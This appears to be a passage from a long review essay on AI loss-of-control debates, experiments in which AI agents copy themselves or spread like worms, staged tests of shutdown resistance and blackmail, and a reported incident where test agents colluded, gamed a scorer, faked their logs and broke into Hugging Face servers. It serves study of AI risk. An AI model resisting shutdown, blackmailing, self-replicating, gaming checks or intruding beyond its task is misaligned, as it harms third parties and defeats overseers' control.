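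Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Like Carlsmith, they attribute much of human power to technology, so they think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is important to their case because they say control is much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion are unfounded.

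They don't expect people to approve every action an AI takes, because they think such a rule would either lead people to approve actions without checking them or make the system lose out to less safe ones. People can instead audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behavior, give it only the access it needs, and make its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers now supervise machines that do work once done by hand.

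They also expect companies that keep control of their AI to do better in the market. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where buyers can't judge safety, as in meatpacking or aviation a century ago, regulation can make companies pay for the harm they cause.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a takeover soon after a model passes some test, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario assumes a slow transition. If adoption takes forty years, people have forty years to notice and respond, but they could also spend those years handing over control. Companies lose customers over failures that people notice, such as a car crash, but no similar market pressure stops a government from gradually ceasing to need its taxpayers.

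The two sides disagree mainly about whether supervising AI will remain human work. If it does, people will keep earning wages and will be able to stop the machines by stopping work, so the argument for a gradual loss of control fails at its first step. If AI systems come to do most of the supervising, the comparison with factory workers no longer holds. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out one of the strongest pressures to delegate, and they say they don't know what will come after the world they describe.

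*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* tentatively interprets Narayanan as expecting a continuous path over the next few decades to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" would be an odd word for that.

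### What figures on delegation can show

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey that found that in August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most used it rarely, however, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Only 20 percent had adopted personal computers within three years of their release, but a chatbot costs much less to try than a computer did in the early 1980s. These figures are more than two years old and mostly concern people asking chatbots for help, so they are weak evidence of how much firms delegate to agents today.

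Newer counts of companies that have scaled up their use of AI agents wouldn't show how much control has passed to machines either. Suppose one company has ten thousand agents sorting invoices, with a clerk approving every payment, while another has a single agent that sets prices and chooses suppliers without anyone checking its decisions. Both might report that they have scaled up. The first uses AI far more, but the second has handed over more control.

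The share of decisions that nobody reviews can be a misleading measure of how much control people have lost. Computers make many stock trades without a person looking at each one. But after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. People set those limits and can change them, so they keep some control over trades they don't review. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has almost no control, even though each decision counts as reviewed.

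Kulveit and colleagues propose more useful measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. It would also help to know how often people overrule a system and whether an organization could still do the work if it switched the system off.

Permanent loss of control requires more than dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. It points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who defers to a chatbot about a tax form hasn't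 necessarily lost anything, but deferring becomes a problem if the advice distorts their view of reality or leads to value judgments that aren't really their own.

### Owners, voters and loyal advisers

Davidson's main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people don't need wages to be rich. By default, humans own the automated firms. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition among copies may push the wages down to the cost of running them, if more computing power can be built quickly. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at more than half and give the proceeds to people.

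Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments and can't sell their labour may have nothing to fall back on. It may also be hard to own the right assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital won't protect people's power during very rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs who owned newer kinds of capital. Those entrepreneurs were human, though, so the example doesn't show that owners can lose power to their machines.

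The right to vote might protect people even if they own nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents. It argues that if such corporations came to control much of the economy, governments could tax and redistribute their wealth, and people would still have the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that voting rights and formal authority could survive while actual power moved elsewhere. It reasons that people lose some of the expertise they need to challenge decisions each time one is made without them.

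Britain's monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power, since the government still acts in the king's name long after the king stopped governing. But the kings lost power through open conflict, including the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. People who hold power usually notice when they are losing it, and many fight to keep it. A gradual loss of control to machines is more plausible if each step makes those people richer or safer for the time being, because they then see nothing obvious to resist.

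Davidson also expects truthful AI advisers to help. If developers learn to build them, leaders could ask them whether they are on course to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead AI development, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly doubts that the scenario is plausible if faithful AI costs little more than the alternative.

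One argument is that people come to rely on AI advisers in a way that is hard to test for beforehand. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning its answers. Because those answers cause the change, testing before release whether any single answer can do much harm will miss the problem.

Another commenter on LessWrong tentatively suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An adviser that faithfully serves a person's wishes will also serve their wish to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief, so the person may end up much worse off even if the adviser never disobeys. Developers could build an adviser that pushes its user to think harder, but then the developers or the adviser would be partly steering the user. A third commenter replies that some people will listen to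 good advice and keep their influence, so humanity would lose some control, perhaps a great deal, but not all of it. This seems right as long as those people can still act on the advice.

Delegating some decisions to AI may even increase people's control over what they care about. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that were aligned and more competent than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of what it values without directly controlling AI systems. That is reasonable, but it makes trust in the systems much more important, especially if people give up the ability to take decisions back.

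### Rule by machines and rule by their owners

Most of the chain from wages to elections leads to something like Kaczynski's other outcome, with a few officials, executives and shareholders as the elite, rather than to rule by machines. Davidson finds this much more convincing than the claim that everyone, including that elite, would lose power. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's rough guess, but several commenters on LessWrong also think power would more probably end up with a few people.

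For machines to rule, the people at the top would have to lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen mainly through competition. A general who insists on approving every strike may lose to one who doesn't, and a chief executive who slows down to understand each decision may lose the company. Institutions also have their own interests, so an AI system that serves a ministry faithfully may protect the ministry's budget and procedures against the minister, as human officials sometimes do. Davidson asks why a few dozen very powerful people, with excellent advice, would let this happen. Competition could explain part of it, but they would have to keep competing even after they could see that they were all about to lose control, when they would have strong reason to make a deal.

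Davidson tried seriously to make the scenario work, imagining about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Using slightly misaligned systems pays well, so people adopt beliefs that justify using them. Many come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own goals, and they choose advisers who play down the risks. People who object use AI less and gradually lose their share of the economy. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. It still relies on some misalignment, although the systems never try to seize power.

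The difference also affects which measures would help. Making AI systems more obedient to their owners reduces the risk of rule by machines, but it could make rule by a few people easier, because an army of obedient machines has no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The two might look the same to ordinary citizens, who might have no influence under either. Under rule by a few people, however, someone can still make the machines stop. Christiano described how leaders might discover that they had lost this control, when they issue an order to an automated army and it ignores them.

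## Experiments on whether AI models can copy themselves

If an automated army ignores an order, its leader can still try to cut its power, but that is much harder if the system has copies running on other people's computers. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI agents can make such copies, and success rates have risen quickly. But the tests differ greatly in how much the agent has to do for itself, though a headline like "AI can now replicate itself" would fit almost any of them.

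To make a working copy of itself, an agent has to gain the use of another computer powerful enough to run the model. It has to transfer the weights there, which can range from a few gigabytes to more than a terabyte. It also has to install an inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests, and set up a harness with instructions.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to make the copy or to do part of the work, so the results are evidence about whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would try to without being told.

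### Testing one step at a time

In 2023, the research group METR published an early test made up of 12 tasks that an AI agent might face if it had to support itself and spread without help. Four simple agents, built on models of that time, completed only the easiest ones. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a larger set of tasks, described in *RepliBench* by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The paper divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of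 tasks.

An agent can succeed at least once in ten tries without being reliable. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Whether one success in ten tries is enough depends on the step. An agent can easily repeat a failed installation, but a failed attempt to steal weights might alert the people guarding them.

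AISI ran seven leading models on these tasks and found that none could yet do every part. The best five were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to install copies of themselves on the computers they obtained and to keep access to those computers. One of the harder tasks required an agent to place copies of itself across a network and then tested whether a copy could do the same.

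AI models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025, according to a December 2025 AISI report cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

This is good evidence that models are getting better at the parts of replication, but their average success rate across those parts doesn't reliably predict whether they can complete the whole process. If replication has five stages and an agent passes each of them 60 percent of the time, it will pass all five on the first try only about 8 percent of the time. Retrying would raise that figure, but it would be zero if the agent couldn't do one of the stages at all. AISI did not claim that success on every component would guarantee replication from start to finish.

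### Copying to a machine that is already open

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had produced working copies of themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* says the researchers gave each model a harness for planning and running commands. In ten trials each, Llama made a separate working copy five times and Qwen nine times.

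In one scenario, the researchers set up the agent to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In the other, they told it to make a copy of itself that would then make another. BGR rightly stresses that the agents were following instructions in both scenarios, although their behavior sounds like self-preservation.

The same group reported a further study in March 2025. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, which is less than half the size of the earlier models, copied itself in 70 percent of trials with a simple harness.

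Critics said, correctly, that the task was easy. The agent already had access to the place where the copy would go, the weights and suitable hardware were available, and nobody was defending the systems involved. The task took roughly 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. A competent administrator could write an ordinary script to do the same job. The success rate is also uncertain, because five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 24 and 76 percent.

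The agents coped with surprises, which a script couldn't have done. When files were missing or programs conflicted, they worked out what was wrong and fixed it, sometimes by restarting the system. Autonomous replication requires adjusting to obstacles, and the agents showed a modest form of this. At the time, Google and OpenAI were publicly optimistic that self-replicating AI was far off, based on their own tests of Gemini 1.0 and o1. The Fudan results made that optimism harder to justify for the copying itself, but the experiments didn't test whether an AI could get onto someone else's computer.

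### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, working mostly at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in one experiment. Each run used two sealed-off environments on one server, standing in for separate computers. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other held a web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers prompted the agent to break in, obtain login details and install a full copy of a model and its harness, and no human took part after that. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a request.

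Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so the Qwen agents copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, out of the agents' reach, so Claude and GPT installed a Qwen model of about 119 gigabytes instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs that it didn't refuse, which shows that it is good at installing a model on a computer it has broken into. It did not copy itself. To do so, it would first have had to get its own weights off Anthropic's servers, which the test did not include.

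The counts for each stage show where the runs failed:

| Runs that reached each stage | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 | 48 |
| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Weights in place | 8 | 32 | 35 | 27 |
| Inference server started | 4 | 26 | 34 | 16 |
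| Copy answered a request | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) | 16 (33%) |

Nearly all of the rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months came from improvement in the steps after the break-in, which were moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. Claude Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer and then failed at the last step. The break-in was so easy that even the oldest of the three Claude models took control of the target every time, so the test can't measure how much better these models have become at hacking. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

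The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it raises the rate considerably for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse but only 15 percent of all runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124, and counting those runs lowers its rate from 19 percent to 7 percent. Refusals offer less protection in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

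Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded a third of the time. I would not lean on that comparison.

The two models used different harnesses, and Qwen had a smaller file to move and a helper agent for the second half of the job. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are also compatible with a true success rate of about 22 to 47 percent. A safer conclusion is that a model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, can sometimes do the whole job.

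Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies, forming a chain. They rented four computers from different providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second computer and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there, with the last copy still working.

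The one reported chain shows that three steps in a row are possible, but not how often they would succeed. Results from the larger Qwen3.5-122B allow a rough estimate. It succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, with each later step starting from a saved copy of an earlier success. If those rates held in an unbroken chain without retries, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three steps. An escaped agent could retry, and newer models would probably do better.

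Air and colleagues acknowledge that they greatly simplified the test. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, lacked the defences a real company would normally have, and stored login details in a way that real applications rarely do. The prompt gave the target's address. Every target had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are also reachable and poorly enough protected, and they didn't test this.

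Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a similar complaint from Jamieson O'Reilly that the test environments were weak. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the outside expert Casanova-Mazet thought the "genuinely new" part was the trajectory, meaning the improvement from one model to the next. Both seem right. The targets were easy to hack, but they were equally easy for every model, so the improvement is real.

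Developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safety policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### A worm that worked out its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, and people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it reached. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in June 2026, before peer review.

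The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a closed network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave every machine weaknesses that are common in real company networks. Nobody steered the worm during a run. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62 percent of the network), give or take about three machines. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

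Only some of these copies included the model's weights. Where the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it installed the weights and ran the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent its queries to a model running elsewhere on the network. The Toronto worm installed itself on almost nine tenths of the machines it controlled, whereas Palisade's agents often took control and then failed to get a copy running. The agent-only copies probably explain much of this difference, because a small program is much easier to install than a hundred gigabytes of weights. However, the program is useless once it loses contact with a machine that has the weights.

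The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip. Researchers had previously dismissed models of this size as too weak for the job, because the models lose track of what they have found, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough and that their main problem is a lack of security knowledge, so they designed a harness that supplies this knowledge when the model needs it and keeps track of discoveries. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

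Building that harness took a lot of human skill, so the experiment is a fair test of what a capable attacker could build but a less direct test of what a model could do alone with ordinary tools. Like Palisade's test, it can't show how far the worm would get in a typical company, because every test machine had a security hole. The researchers withheld parts of the method and plan to give access only to vetted colleagues, which is sensible but makes the result harder for others to check.

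They also gave the worm no means of hiding and didn't tell it to cover its tracks, so a malicious version might last longer against defenders.

### Cheap devices instead of data centres

If a replicating model needs expensive chips, defenders have a limited number of places to watch. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether a model could replicate without such chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to spread among household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

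In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got an inference server running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from hobbyists' circuit boards and Apple computers to data centre chips. This is the best evidence in the post for adaptability, because an ordinary worm can't work out how to use a device that its author never considered.

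Another experiment spread a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 10,000 tokens to install one copy would need about seven hours just to write them. Zhou and Freeman accept that such replicators might be slow, taking days to double in number.

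The replication test used eight Android devices emulated in software on rented servers. The researchers had left the same entry point open on each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on the devices. It directed the work from a separate server, and the model it installed on each device was Llama 3.1 8B, which has about one ninetieth as many parameters. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller ones could ask a larger model for help, but they couldn't use that help effectively.

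Anthropic tested different models on the separate abilities an AI would need to copy itself across household devices. Small models could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware, and a very large one, GLM-5.2, could direct the spread. The threat requires a single model that can do both and is small enough to run on the devices, and as Tom's Hardware points out, the experiments did not produce one. Switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, whereas a true replicator should be able to keep spreading after any one server is shut down.

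Security specialists had mixed reactions. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction.

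*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) features critics, including Michael Bailey, and presents the threat as less novel than it seems. That view has considerable merit, since the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 without using AI. A worm that has to carry gigabytes of model weights is also slower and easier to notice than a conventional one, which is tiny. AI would have to make up for this by getting into devices that a fixed program can't, and eight identical emulated devices with the same security hole are a poor test of that.

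### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman projected that if models with 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. Models of this size can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* made the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, whereas Zhou and Freeman projected only that they would match GLM-5.2 by then. The projection also refers to a simplified test, and The Straits Times notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from it.

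It is too early to judge the projection. When Bonifacic wrote about it on October 31, it was less than three weeks old and the year had two months left. Chris Canal, whom he quotes, gave a later date, the summer of 2027. A fair check would be whether a new model of at most 30 billion parameters can complete the sequence in the same eight-device test without a larger model's help.

Palisade's results make the projection more believable. To match GLM-5.2, a model under the limit would have to do the same work with about one twenty-fifth of the parameters, but Qwen3.6-27B is already under the limit and copied itself in a third of its runs. Small models are also improving at this kind of task. Palisade tested two successive Qwen models of 35 billion parameters, and the older one never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did so in four of 31.

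However, Qwen3.6-27B and its copies ran on data-centre chips. A small model could meet the projection on Anthropic's test and still run far too slowly on a network of television boxes to spread before the owners replaced or repaired the boxes. The projection's outcome will therefore be stronger evidence about the models' skill than about whether household devices can support them.

### Why a copy on request is not independent survival

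To survive independently, an agent would have to keep finding and holding computers that nobody prepared for it. The experiments differ in how much of this they required:

| Experiment | Where the target came from | Getting in | What the agent installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Researchers supplied it | Already open to the agent | The agent's own model |
| Air and colleagues | Researchers gave its address | Agent had to break in | Its own model (Qwen) or a Qwen model (Claude and GPT) |
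| Guan and colleagues | Agent explored a closed network | Agent had to break in | The agent program, plus its model where the hardware allowed |
| Zhou and Freeman | Eight prepared devices on a test network | Researchers left an entrance open | A much smaller model |

The Toronto worm came closest, since it found its own targets and kept going for a week. But it only had to search 33 machines, all of them vulnerable. On the open internet, an agent would have to search huge numbers of computers, most of them either adequately protected or too weak to run a model. It would also have to replace copies faster than it lost them, which depends as much on defenders as on the agent.

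Taking over a computer and keeping control of it are different skills. Palisade counted a run as a success once the copy answered a request, so its results don't show whether the copy would have kept running or whether an administrator would have noticed it. AISI directly tested whether models could stay on a computer, and in 2025 this was among the things they did worst.

Some of these limits may make the danger look smaller than it is. Palisade did no special training and used general-purpose harnesses, and both Palisade and the Toronto researchers expect the same models to do more with better harnesses. Someone who wanted to release an AI worm could also make up for what the agent lacks by picking the targets, paying for the first computer and rewriting the harness whenever it failed. An agent acting alone would have to do all of that, which none of these experiments required.

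## Tests and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Researchers have mostly relied on staged tests to learn what AI agents do unasked. They put a model in a situation where copying itself, avoiding a shutdown or harming someone would help it reach its goal, but they don't tell it to do any of those things. A real incident added to this evidence in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

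### Copying that nobody requested

Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 models in two situations, with ten trials of each, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work, and could start extra copies of itself with an ordinary command. In one test, its instructions were to keep its workload within a healthy range and take "appropriate measures" if requests piled up, but they didn't mention copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same laboratory, emphasizes this omission because it means the agent had to come up with the idea of copying on its own.

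A competent human administrator would also start more copies of an overloaded service. Copying alone is no sign of trouble, so Zhang and colleagues looked at how often an agent made more copies than the job needed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, making 66 copies in total. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fixed the overload every time with an average of two copies per trial, and never made too many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", but many of these trials could be described just as accurately as an agent adding too much capacity.

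Some copies did not include a model. Claude and the other closed models ran on their developers' servers, so a "copy" of a Claude agent was only another instance of the program that sends requests to Claude and did not contain the model's weights.

In the other test, an automated process kept removing instances of the agent's service to free up resources, and the agent's "primary mission" was to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials, though it had never done so under heavy load. Qwen2.5-72B made too many in none, compared with ten trials under heavy load. Llama 3.1 70B recognized the threat every time but never made a copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in seven trials by setting up a separate installation that the process did not target.

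In this test, the researchers defined completing the task as escaping, so the agent had to escape both to survive and to carry out its assignment. The test therefore can't show which of the two the agent cared about.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two in variants of the overload test. They first forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials instead of nine. Then they kept the ban and added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With this threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can override its constraints, but with only ten trials of each version, differences this small could easily be chance. The threat made no difference to Qwen3-32B, which copied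 itself in nine trials either way, or to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never did.

The trials with the ban are a little more informative because some models ignored it. The paper's text reports that the whole Claude series obeyed, but its figures show Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials despite the ban. Even the copying under the ban may reflect confusion more than defiance, because the ban left the agents no obvious way to do their assigned job.

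In December 2025, AISI reported that it had no evidence of models replicating spontaneously. The Shanghai results don't contradict that, because every agent in them had a task that more copies would help with and ready access to the tool for making copies.

### Resisting shutdown and replacement

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade, the group that ran one of the copying experiments. As Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that switched it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

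Thorstad doesn't find the resistance surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Palisade changed the instructions to tell the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers explained that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its work, the figure was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent once they said that complying took priority over "literally any other instruction".

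A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to ask for the next problem. The models no longer resisted shutdown, including when the team told them that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

This last result is the best evidence so far against a survival drive, at least in this setting. A model that valued its own existence should resist deletion more than an interruption, but these models complied even when facing deletion.

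Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, this was one study of one task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, because two of those twelve, o3 and GPT-5, resisted about nine times in ten until someone told them not to, and people who deploy agents will not always think to do so.

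In 2025, Anthropic ran tests that gave models an opportunity to harm someone. In the version Thorstad outlines, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs when they faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement. In other scenarios they leaked defense blueprints, and in extreme ones they took actions that could have killed people.

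These percentages are the rates at which models chose blackmail in a story that supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret. They don't measure how often a model working in an office would do anything similar. The human writing used to train models includes many stories in which somebody uses a secret like that.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California tests in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers thought the models might be repeating a protective instinct found in human writing, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The behavior became more common when a model had information that other models existed in the scenario. Self-preservation does not explain well why a model would protect a different one, but the behavior would still be a serious problem for anyone who planned to have AI systems supervise each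 other.

### The dispute over motives

Researchers have attributed such results to self-preservation, single-minded pursuit of a task, role-play, or confusion over conflicting instructions. Most of the disagreement is between the first two explanations, and Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote Anthropic's study, allowed for both when he told VentureBeat that a model acted "to preserve itself or accomplish what it thinks it should do".

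The Palisade results best fit the explanation that the models were pursuing their task under unclear instructions. Resistance to shutdown varied with the wording, and it fell most when the wording made clear which instruction took priority. Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model that treats the test as a puzzle may treat getting past the shutdown as the goal. The test could plausibly look like a puzzle, since it gave the model maths problems and told it about the shutdown script.

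A model that avoids a shutdown so that it can finish its maths problems fits what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They never claimed that machines would fear death, so the results don't show that their worry was mistaken. The tests support the idea that capable models can detect when a shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. Encouragingly, they also show that a clear enough instruction can outweigh this reason to avoid shutdown.

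How encouraging this is depends on whether instructions can cover everything. An order to allow shutdowns doesn't cover copying files, hiding mistakes or using someone else's computer, and nobody can list every unwelcome action that might help with some task. Developers could instead give the model a general rule, such as never doing anything they would object to if they knew about it. If models reliably followed such a rule, it would solve much of the problem, and better models should understand it better. The events of July 2026 challenge this view because the agents often understood that they were breaking the rules and carried on.

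### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet. It did not intend to involve Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

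Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

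Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

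On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave a note where other agents could read it, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task by producing the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents spent several days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version didn't include it, so they could have handed in their flags and passed.

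The agents organized this work themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones. Others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to alter the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the agents studied succeeded in faking part of their own record, though only in what appeared to be small trials of the method.

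This led the agents to attack Hugging Face, whose private data they thought might contain clues about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found login details that gave it some access. Others found ways to get much further on July 11, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

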